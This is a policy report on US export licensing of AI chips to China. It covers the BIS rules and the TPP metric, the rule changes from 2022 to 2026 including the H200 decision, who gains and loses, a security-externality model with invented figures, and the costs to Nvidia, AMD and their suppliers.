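# Who gains and who loses from export licensing of AI chips

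## How AI chip export licensing works and whom it affects

Export licensing of AI chips requires companies to get a government's permission before they sell certain processors to certain buyers abroad. AI chips are processors built to train or run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres. The United States has the licensing system with the widest reach, because American companies design most advanced AI chips and US law also covers many chips made in foreign factories. China is the main country it restricts.

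The US government began to license exports of AI chips in October 2022, citing national security. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the aim as limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for the most capable AI models, which have both military and civilian uses. A licence names one seller and one buyer, but it also affects the Taiwanese factory that makes the chip, the Korean company that supplies its memory, American customers who want the same product, Chinese companies that make a competing one, and third countries building their own data centres.

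### What an AI chip is and who makes it

An ordinary chip is generally smaller than a postage stamp and holds billions of components that store, move and process data, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. AI chips are much bigger, often close to the largest size that current manufacturing equipment can print. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that GPUs suit AI because the core of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do far more of these multiplications at once than a general-purpose processor.

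US regulators have at various times limited three properties that buyers of AI chips pay for: how fast the chip calculates, how fast its memory delivers data, and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Memory speed matters because an AI model consists of billions of stored numbers, which the chip must fetch before it can calculate with them. If the memory is too slow, the calculating units stand idle, so manufacturers mount stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor. Connection speed matters because large models need many chips working together.

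No single country makes AI chips entirely on its own. Nvidia and AMD, both based in California, design and sell chips but own no chip factories, so Taiwan's TSMC manufactures their leading products. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory. The Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, and American and Japanese companies build most of the other advanced tools. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the United States and a small number of democratic allies are the only producers of advanced chips and of many inputs to them, and export control is possible only because of that concentration.

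The same concentration leaves the United States dependent on others. It fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips of all kinds that it needs, according to the presidential proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026). Allied governments also have their own licensing powers. The Netherlands blocks sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* notes that this should in principle keep Chinese factories from producing the most advanced generations of chips. China designs its own AI chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series, but Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese production capacity in 2025 was about 5 percent of Nvidia's.

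### The law behind a licence

US export controls on commercial goods rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act authorises the government to keep a list of controlled items and to require licences to export them from the United States, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and decides on applications after other departments have reviewed them. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip applies to BIS and states who will receive it and for what use.

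BIS publishes a review policy for each class of application. Under a *presumption of denial*, it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve, and many companies do not bother to apply. Under *case-by-case review*, it judges each application on its merits against stated conditions, but it can still refuse one that meets them all. When BIS moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

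These policies can change quickly, while chipmakers plan their products years ahead. ECRA exempts BIS from the usual requirement that US agencies give notice and take public comment before issuing a rule, and the January 2026 change took effect the day it was published.

Most AI chips are first shipped from Taiwan, so a law that covered only shipments from American ports would miss them. The *foreign direct product rule* extends US jurisdiction to chips made abroad if their manufacture relied on certain American technology or software, or on factory equipment derived from American technology. Advanced chip factories everywhere use such tools, so a shipment from Taiwan to Shanghai can need permission from Washington even if the chip never enters the United States. According to the trade site Converge Digest, the first AI chip controls already extended US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made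 computing chips in this way.

US licence requirements also depend on who owns the buyer. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence even if the chips are for a data centre in another country, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated in guidance at the end of May 2026. The same rule applies to the other countries in "Country Group D:5", the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and to Macau. Without this rule, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by having the chips delivered to a foreign subsidiary.

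### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure of computing speed with the name total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula starts with a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits that represent each number. TPP is therefore trillions of operations per second times bit length.

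The formula includes bit length because a chip can trade precision for speed. AI chips can typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so without this correction the same chip would score about twice as high in 8-bit mode. If the results still differ between modes, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of US policy in 2026, shows how the calculation works. Nvidia's own specification sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips calculations because at least half of the numbers, in a fixed pattern, are zeros. BIS does not count the gain from sparsity. The server manufacturer's documentation at Lenovo Press lists both rates, and the one without sparsity is 1,979. The manufacturers' figures already count each multiply-accumulate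 step as two operations, so the rest is one multiplication:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying the 16-bit rate of 990 by 16 gives 15,840, the same result apart from rounding. If BIS had counted sparsity, the H200 would have scored 31,664, above the January 2026 rule's ceiling of 21,000, and the rule would have excluded the chip it was written for.

### From the first controls to November 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced the first controls on AI chips for China. They applied to chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's leading products, the A100 and H100, met both conditions. Nvidia kept selling to China by offering the A800 and H800, nearly identical chips with slower connections.

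BIS announced a revision on 17 October 2023 that took effect a month later, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). The revision dropped the connection-speed condition, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences too. It also added a test of *performance density*, TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop manufacturers from avoiding the rule by splitting a powerful processor into several small ones. Nvidia then designed the H20, with far less computing speed but fast memory, to fit under the new limits. In 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory.

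In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier controls had concentrated on China and other countries of concern. The new rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with three tiers of countries, and would have controlled the *weights* of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The administration did not formally rescind the rule for another eighteen months. Some provisions only restated older guidance, and Morrison Foerster describes a long uncertainty over which parts of the rule still applied.

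In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below the published limits, and sales stopped. In July the government reversed itself and told Nvidia that it would grant licences. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would let Nvidia sell the much more powerful H200 to China and would take 25 percent for the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the corresponding rule on 15 January 2026.

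The latest change is an interim final rule published on 19 November 2026, which took effect at once while the Bureau of Industry and Security collects comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, not to the bureau. The rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. It also added a licence requirement for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, and extended licensing to five more countries.

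### A licence in practice: the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule.

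The H200 passes both tests, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. It still needs a licence for every sale to China, because the licence requirement starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with a high performance density. The 21,000 ceiling only determines which policy BIS applies to the request.

The change is large for Chinese buyers. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the B300, the best Nvidia chip on sale in the United States, with the best chip Nvidia could export. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the previous best export, and 3.54 times that of the H200, the same ratio as under the original 2022 controls. The gap in TPP per dollar shrinks from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. These ratios compare theoretical peak speed and leave out memory, where the H20 was comparatively strong, so they probably overstate a Chinese company's gain on tasks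 that depend mainly on memory.

An applicant then has to satisfy BIS on several points, and an application without the required certification goes back to the presumption of denial.

For each chip model, the number of chips going to China and Macau may be at most half the number the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The rule states this limit in total processing performance (TPP), which is the same for every chip of a model. The count runs from the model's launch to the date of the license application, so the allowance grows with American sales. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, put the initial allowance at about 900,000 H200s or equivalent chips. It projected that the allowance would rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter and level off once American customers had moved on to newer models.

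**American supply.** The exporter certifies that its sales to China will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, including orders for other models. It also certifies that production for China will not use factory capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise serve users in the United States.

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons purposes. It must also have the Chinese recipient describe how it screens its customers and physically protects the chips. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The exporter must also verify that the recipient will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

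An independent laboratory must check every shipment in the United States to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes, but it may test just a sample that it selects from each batch. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

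The rule applies only to exports from the United States. The presumption of denial still covers shipments directly from Taiwan to China and sales to Chinese companies' data centres in third countries. A Chinese firm therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s it installs in China than for those it installs abroad.

The 25 percent charge also depends on chips entering the United States, though the licensing rule does not mention it. President Trump imposed it the day before the rule, in the proclamation on semiconductor imports, as a duty on the value of certain advanced chips. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs and most other domestic uses are exempt. The law firm Pillsbury points out that this leaves, for practical purposes, chips on their way to China. The proclamation sets two narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, one of which fits the H200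 and the other AMD's MI325X. It also rules out "drawback", the refund importers can usually claim when they re-export goods.

A lawful H200 sale to China therefore passes through the United States. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, the finished chip enters the United States, the importer pays the duty, a laboratory tests a sample, and only then can the chip leave for China under its licence. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, regard the detour through an American laboratory as a way to collect the tariff. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead says the licence conditions are meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not overtake American capabilities or supply, and that exports do not use up factory capacity that American customers need. In the bureau's announcement of the rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler also said the sales would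 "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### The parties and their stakes

The table lists what each party could gain or lose when the United States requires licences to export AI chips. Some of the entries conflict because strict and lenient licensing policies benefit different people, sometimes within the same country.

| Party | Could gain | Could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers, such as Nvidia and AMD | A lawful route to Chinese customers when BIS approves a sale | Sales that BIS refuses, delays or caps; the cost of redesigned chips and paperwork |
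| US government | Slower growth of China's computing power; bargaining power over buyers; revenue from the import duty | Foreign reliance on American chips; strength of its own chip industry |
| American buyers of AI chips | Priority over Chinese orders | Chips and factory capacity that go to licensed exports |
| Allied suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Orders that American companies may not fill | Orders that depended on sales to China; freedom to set their own export policy |
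| Chinese AI developers | Better chips than domestic ones when BIS grants licences | The most advanced chips; certainty about future supply |
| Chinese chipmakers, such as Huawei | Customers who cannot buy American chips | Foreign manufacturing tools and memory; customers, when BIS grants licences |
| Buyer countries outside China | Access to American chips in return for commitments | Time, money and some freedom to choose partners and customers |

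## Why a sale can profit the chipmaker and harm others

A chipmaker decides whether to sell by comparing what it earns with what it spends. If the chips later help a rival country's armed forces, the harm falls on other people and doesn't appear in the accounts of the chipmaker or the buyer. Economists call this a *security externality*, meaning harm to a country's security that results from a sale and that neither the seller nor the buyer pays for. It gives governments an economic reason to intervene in a deal that both companies want.

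*Power and Resilience* (Kooi 2024) derives a "national security externality" from four premises. Countries that might fight usually bargain instead, and the country that would lose less from a conflict can hold out for better terms. Economic decisions, such as what to build and whom to trade with, affect how much each country would lose. Private companies make many of those decisions. No market rewards a company for the bargaining power it creates for its country or charges it for the bargaining power it gives away. A chip sale can therefore leave China better prepared for a conflict and weaken the American position in later negotiations without reducing Nvidia's profit.

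### What does not count as a security externality

Whether a sale is legal is a separate question from whether it harms others. Nvidia could sell its A800 to China without a licence until the US government tightened its rules in October 2023, but the chip could do the same harm before and after the change. A dealer who ships one controlled chip to a Shanghai clinic without a licence breaks the law but probably harms nobody's security.

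Losses from ordinary commercial rivalry do not count either. If the Chinese company Alibaba uses American chips to undercut Amazon's cloud service, Amazon loses money while Alibaba's customers pay less. Amazon's loss matters for security only if it would weaken the United States in a conflict or leave it dependent on a rival. The IMF's *Rethinking Free Trade* (2026) includes, among its questions for policymakers, how to choose which goods to control for security without unnecessary protectionism. Kooi argues that a government that needs an industry in wartime should subsidise it directly rather than restrict trade to protect it.

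When BIS refuses a licence, Nvidia loses revenue. Nvidia bears this trade loss and already takes it into account, but the state should still count it as a cost of refusing.

Politicians often combine these claims. At a January 2026 congressional hearing, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said China buys American chips to take them from an American company, to put a Chinese company ahead of an American one, or to make its military better than the American military (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*). Only the military claim plainly describes a security externality. An American company that cannot get a chip faces a shortage, and a Chinese company's success is commercial rivalry unless it adds to China's national power.

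### Three security goals that can conflict

Governments use the word "security" for at least three goals: to deny chips to a rival's military; to keep a lead in AI, which could bring economic and military strength; and to prevent anyone from misusing AI, for example to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats competition between states separately from terrorism, because even rival states share an interest in keeping AI chips away from terrorist groups and small pariah states.

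The January 2026 rule has conditions that serve each goal. It excludes military users, caps China's purchases at half of American purchases, and requires Chinese buyers to screen their customers.

A single sale can serve one goal and hurt another. If a Chinese AI company buys H200s under licence instead of smuggled chips, it may get more chips and so narrow the American lead. But the chips will be at a known address, with an operator that has promised to screen users, which can make misuse harder. A sale to a data centre in a friendly country can strengthen the American lead by earning money for research and winning customers for American technology, but it also makes misuse easier if the operator rents computing power to anyone who pays.

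This helps explain why the two sides in Washington often don't address each other's arguments. BIS defends the H200 sales as good for American technology, which is an argument about the US technological lead. Many critics object that the chips will strengthen the Chinese military, and both claims could be true of the same shipment.

### When the chipmaker applies and when the state should approve

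A simple model shows where the interests of a chipmaker and a licensing state separate. The chipmaker applies for a licence when

profit from the licensed sale > profit from the next-best sale

The next-best sale matters because the chips, or the factory capacity used to make them, could go to another customer. The state should approve when

total benefit > harm × (1 − s)

Total benefit is what the licensing country gains if it allows the sale rather than refusing it: the chipmaker's extra profit and any gains to its suppliers, workers and taxpayers. Harm is the damage the sale would do if the buyer could get no other computing power. The variable *s* is the share of the purchased computing power that the buyer would have obtained anyway from a domestic maker, a foreign competitor or a smuggler. If *s* is 1, a refusal prevents no harm and only costs the chipmaker money.

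The following figures are invented. A chipmaker can sell a batch of chips to either a Chinese buyer or a European one. The two columns differ only in how easily the Chinese buyer can find a substitute.

| Invented example, in millions of dollars | Few substitutes | Many substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the Chinese sale | 20 | 20 |
| Profit from the European sale | 15 | 15 |
| Chipmaker's gain | 5 | 5 |
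| Other benefits at home | 1 | 1 |
| Harm before the discount | 30 | 30 |
| Share the buyer would have obtained anyway | 40% | 90% |
| Harm that the sale causes | 18 | 3 |
| Chipmaker's decision | Apply | Apply |
| State's decision | Refuse | Approve |

When the buyer has few substitutes, the chipmaker gains 5 million dollars from a sale that does 18 million dollars of harm. The harm shrinks as *s*, the share of the computing power the buyer would find elsewhere, rises. Above 80 percent, the harm is less than the sale's total benefit of 6 million dollars, so the state and the chipmaker both favor the sale. Two officials who agree about everything else can therefore reach opposite decisions if one expects *s* to be 70 percent and the other expects 90 percent.

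The harm is even harder to estimate. Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, inferred from military spending that the United States values winning a possible conflict with China at 2.5 times its annual economic output, though the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about existing weapons stocks. US output is roughly 30 trillion dollars, so a sale that lowered the American chance of winning by one in a million, a change too small to measure, would do about 75 million dollars of harm.

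### Why a charge must be close to the harm

A charge on the sale can make the chipmaker take the harm into account. In the example, a charge of 18 million dollars would stop the sale to the buyer with few substitutes. A charge of 3 million on the sale to the buyer with many substitutes would leave the chipmaker a gain of 2 million, so that sale would go ahead. A flat charge works less well, because at 4 million dollars both sales go ahead, including the harmful one, and at 6 million neither does. Collecting the money does not undo the harm. The actual US duty of 25 percent depends on the value of the chips, not on who will use them.

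Alekseev and Lin conclude that such an export tax should rise with the share of sales that ends up with the foreign military and with the weight a government gives to winning a conflict. It should fall with the share that returns to consumers at home inside imported products. In their illustration, about 20 cents of every dollar of US chip exports to China goes to the Chinese military, and about 10 cents comes back to American buyers in electronics. A tax raises the price for both the military and those buyers. The tax should be lower if China can easily replace American chips with its own.

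If a government can choose only between free trade and a ban, a ban is the better choice in their model once the ideal tax is high enough. Congress is close to banning sales of the best chips to China. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. For at least 18 months, the act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation ahead of the H200.

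### The case that more chips in China harm American security

The argument for refusing sales to China has five premises, and each can fail separately.

*Imported chips add substantially to China's computing power.* IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese factories can make the equivalent of 227,400 to 606,400 chips of the H200's generation a year. The initial allowance of about 900,000 H200s under the January rule would equal one and a half to four years of that output. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). China may not receive all the approved chips, however. Chinese officials discouraged purchases in January, and Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China by mid-November without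 explaining why, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

*The Chinese military can use what civilian companies buy.* China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove barriers between its commercial sector and its military development. Mast, though concerned about the sales, pointed out at the January hearing that the rule forbids sales to military users and restricts their remote access. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, replied that the ban on military use would be very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce.

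*More computing power would make that military much stronger.* Pottinger told the hearing that H200s would improve Chinese capabilities in nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones and biological warfare. His forecast does not establish how many chips each use needs. A government can also give its armed forces priority access to the chips it already has. Extra imports would then mostly help civilian users, and the sale would threaten the American lead in AI more than the military balance.

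*China's gain is a loss for the United States.* Some Republicans disagree, arguing that the sales give Washington some control by making China rely on a chip it cannot make. Kooi's model partly supports them, because in it a country can weaken an adversary's bargaining position by trading on easy terms in peacetime and cutting trade in a conflict. But chips are durable and, as IAPS notes, an H200 has no "kill-switch", so a later cut-off would stop new deliveries but leave the installed chips running.

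*Refusing the sale prevents the harm.* A refusal also gives Chinese companies a reason to develop their own products. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 US rule on exports with military uses. They compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported goods BIS considered restricting but left out. Imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent relative to their earlier level, but the affected companies raised research spending by 49.1 percent. The rule covered a wide range of industrial goods, and more research does not guarantee a competitive AI chip. Still, the result means that a refusal today can raise the share *s* in the model for later sales.

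### Three buyers of the same chip

The rules measure the chip, but the harm depends mostly on the buyer. Imagine three customers that each order the same model.

A Chinese hospital group wants chips to analyse scans. As long as it uses them itself, the sale hardly affects any of the three security goals, and domestic chips might do the same work. Even a modest profit would justify approval. The remaining risk is that the group resells the chips or rents out spare capacity. The January rule nonetheless applies the same review policy to its application as to one from a large cloud company.

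A Chinese cloud company with thousands of civilian customers and a few military ones can reassign computing power between them through software, and the exporter in California cannot see the change. IAPS adds that a buyer who receives hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction has little to fear from losing later purchases. The harm could therefore be large even if most customers are harmless.

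The House Foreign Affairs Committee's documents show BIS approvals for Alibaba and Tencent, both of which the US Department of War designates as Chinese Military Companies. BIS therefore does not treat the designation as an automatic reason to refuse. The designation does not prove that the armed forces use either company's data centres, and BIS applies its own definition of a military user.

Suppose a university in an allied country wants to buy chips for research. The sale does not directly help a rival's military, and American scientists may benefit from the results without paying for them. The externality, or effect on others, may therefore be positive, and the chipmaker may sell the university too few chips if a commercial customer offers a higher price. A small risk of misuse remains if outsiders can break into the university's computers.

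### Why American buyers of chips favour limits

In the earlier example, the customer who went without chips was European, and the American government did not count that loss. When chips are scarce, the customer who goes without may be American. Suppose an American company would have gained 4 million dollars from the chips beyond the price it would have paid. The total benefit of the sale to China then falls from 6 million dollars to 2 million, which is less than the 3 million of harm the sale does even when the chips have many substitutes. The government should then refuse a sale it would otherwise have approved.

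The American customer's loss is commercial, unless the delay also reduces the United States' lead in AI. That loss gives cloud companies and AI developers their own reason to support export limits, whatever they think about the Chinese military, because limits could bring them chips sooner and leave their Chinese competitors with fewer.

Their main bill was the GAIN AI Act, which members of both houses introduced in autumn 2025. It would require chipmakers to meet American demand before shipping to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Coinlive's *Amazon Joins Microsoft In Backing Legislation To Restrict Nvidia Chip Exports* says the government would deny export licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more while American buyers were still waiting for them. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reports that supporters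 described the bill as a way to relieve shortages at home.

Microsoft publicly backed the act, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it too, according to a press report that Reuters relayed but could not immediately verify. The AI developer Anthropic also supported it, while Meta and Google took no position. The backers stood to gain more than priority in buying chips. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) describes a clause that would let "trusted entities" export chips without individual licences, making it easier for American cloud companies to equip their data centres abroad. Amazon and Microsoft also design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

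Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act, arguing that it would restrict competition and limit the computing power available to other countries. According to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*, some government officials doubted that the act was necessary, because the Commerce Department already had the power to enforce export controls. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the act would also restrict older chips that pose no threat to national security. As alternatives to the act, Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* recommended more clean energy for data centres, policies to attract AI engineers and support for innovation.

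A rule that gives American buyers priority is also a poor test of whether a sale harms security. It would block a sale to a Chinese hospital during a shortage, but would not block one to a cloud company with military customers once American orders had been filled.

### Why BIS can hardly check the supply certificates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote similar priorities into its January 2026 rule, under which exporters certify that they will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American users. The certification about delays allows for "normal lead times". BIS says it "will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of an exporter's certifications, by any method it considers appropriate.

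IAPS argues that BIS has no reliable way to verify either promise. The exporter profits from certifying that there will be no delay, and BIS would learn of one only if a customer complained and could link the delay to an export. A customer that needs Nvidia's chips next year may prefer not to complain. The allowance for normal lead times also lets the exporter call a long wait normal.

Factory capacity is even harder to check, because BIS would have to know what TSMC would have made without the Chinese order. That would require access to TSMC's order books and internal communications. A delayed customer has a motive to report the delay, but a factory that is selling all it can make has no reason to report which orders displaced others.

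BIS also has limited staff for such work. In January 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove and another member of Congress proposed hiring 25 more technical experts. Kamlager-Dove said the loss of specialists over the previous year had significantly weakened the bureau's ability to administer export controls, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*.

IAPS had warned that checks would be especially difficult if BIS came under political pressure to approve sales. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Under Secretary Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary of that report, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, Kessler sometimes did so over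 other agencies' objections.

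## What licensing costs chipmakers

A government that refuses, delays or caps chip sales can cost a chipmaker money in four ways. The company loses sales. It may have to write off stock made for customers it can no longer supply. It may spend less on research, because a smaller market makes new designs less profitable. And it has to order parts and design products without knowing what the next rule will allow. Company accounts show lost sales and unsold stock fairly well, but not the research projects a company never started. That lost research matters most for security, because the United States relies on the same companies to keep its technology ahead of China's.

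### Lost sales and unsold stock

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, so it had few other buyers for the chip when the US government began to require a licence in April 2025. In the quarter ending 27 April 2025, it recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock it no longer expected to sell and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. It also reported that it could not ship a further $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. AMD had a similar chip for China, the MI308, and recorded a charge of about $800 million in the following quarter. Each charge was about a tenth of the company's revenue for the quarter.

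Write-offs and lost sales overlap, so adding them overstates the loss. If a chip costs $40 to make and would have sold for $100, a company that has to scrap it loses $100, made up of the $40 it spent and the $60 profit it expected. Adding the $40 write-off to the $100 in lost revenue counts the $40 twice.

| Quarter | Event | Amount, billions of dollars | Company's total revenue, billions of dollars | Share of revenue |
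|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | Nvidia writes off H20 stock and supply orders | 4.5 | 44.1 | 10.2% |
| February to April 2025 | Nvidia cannot ship H20 orders | 2.5 | 44.1 | 5.7% |
| April to June 2025 | AMD writes off MI308 stock | 0.8 | 7.7 | 10.4% |
| August to October 2025 | Nvidia sells H20s | 0.05 | 57.0 | 0.1% |
| August to October 2026 | Nvidia sells licensed Hopper products to China | 2.4 | 115.8 | 2.1% |

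Sales stayed low even after Washington agreed to license the H20 again. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, H20 sales were only about $50 million for the quarter because of geopolitical problems and stronger competition in China. A year later, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the chip generation that includes the H200) to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion.

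When Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, it forecast revenue of 130 billion dollars for the next quarter, up from 115.8 billion, with no sales of data-centre processors to China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). The forecast quarter is a week longer than usual.

US licensing only partly explains the low sales in 2026, because Beijing also restricted H200 imports. The 2025 write-offs are better evidence of what licensing costs chipmakers, because a US licence requirement directly caused them.

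The largest estimate of lost sales comes from Nvidia. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, valued the Chinese market for data-centre chips at about 50 billion dollars a year. That is 12.5 billion a quarter, or 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue at the time and 11 percent a year later. Huang had a reason to give a high number, and Nvidia could earn that much only if it could offer more competitive chips and Beijing let Chinese companies buy them. For the whole American chip industry, the technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) estimated a first-year loss of 77 billion dollars from a hypothetical full break with China.

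Customers outside China also buy the H200, so when Nvidia is denied a license to sell H200s to China, it can often sell them elsewhere and lose only the difference in profit. It had no alternative buyers for most of its H20s.

### Planning around rules that may change

Chipmakers commit money to suppliers long before they sell the chips. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in its latest report, according to secwatch.observer. Most of that should be safe from export rules, because most of Nvidia's customers are outside China. But a rule that takes effect immediately can turn the share meant for Chinese customers into a loss, as the H20 decision did.

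With a year's notice of the license requirement, Nvidia could have ordered fewer H20s, but Chinese companies could also have used the year to stockpile them. The government can therefore reduce chipmakers' losses from sudden restrictions only by giving the target country more time to prepare.

Nvidia has responded by leaving China out of its forecasts. In its first outlook after the January 2026 rule made H200 sales to China possible, it assumed no revenue from data-centre processors there. It made the same assumption in November, after a quarter with $2.4 billion of such sales. A cautious forecast for investors does not prove that Nvidia's engineers ignore Chinese demand. But a company that expects no revenue from China will not start a five-year project that depends on Chinese orders, so the money from an unexpected licence comes too late to influence what it designs.

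Nvidia's unexplained halt in AI chip sales to China in November 2026 shows how much a chipmaker has to guess about. Beijing was holding back approval for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report relayed by AsiaOne. Their owner may need new US permission to send them to a different buyer. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports that the company's China sales also faced more scrutiny in Washington after Huang resigned. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

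### How earlier controls affected American suppliers

The most detailed evidence on lost customers comes from the years before the AI boom. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happens to American companies when BIS restricts exports to one of their Chinese customers. BIS keeps several lists of such customers. The best known is the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence for American goods and usually cannot get one.

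The economists matched these lists with a commercial database of suppliers and customers. The study's first version, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), describes a share-price sample of 156 American suppliers and 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS listed one of their customers. For each occasion, the economists used a standard model of stock returns to predict how the supplier's shares would have moved without the news, then compared this with how they actually moved from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after.

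The suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent further than the model predicted. That extra drop cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers. The listings are the likely cause, because prices had not fallen noticeably before the announcements and most of the drop came within a few days.

Crosignani and colleagues compared affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no listed customers, following both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent, their workforce by 7.1 percent, and their operating profit by a quarter of its usual level. Banks lent them less and charged them higher interest. Their spending on buildings and equipment did not clearly fall.

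The suppliers also gave up business that the law still allowed. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and started 60 to 68 percent fewer relationships with new Chinese customers. The economists suggest that suppliers feared these customers would resell to listed companies, or that BIS would list them next.

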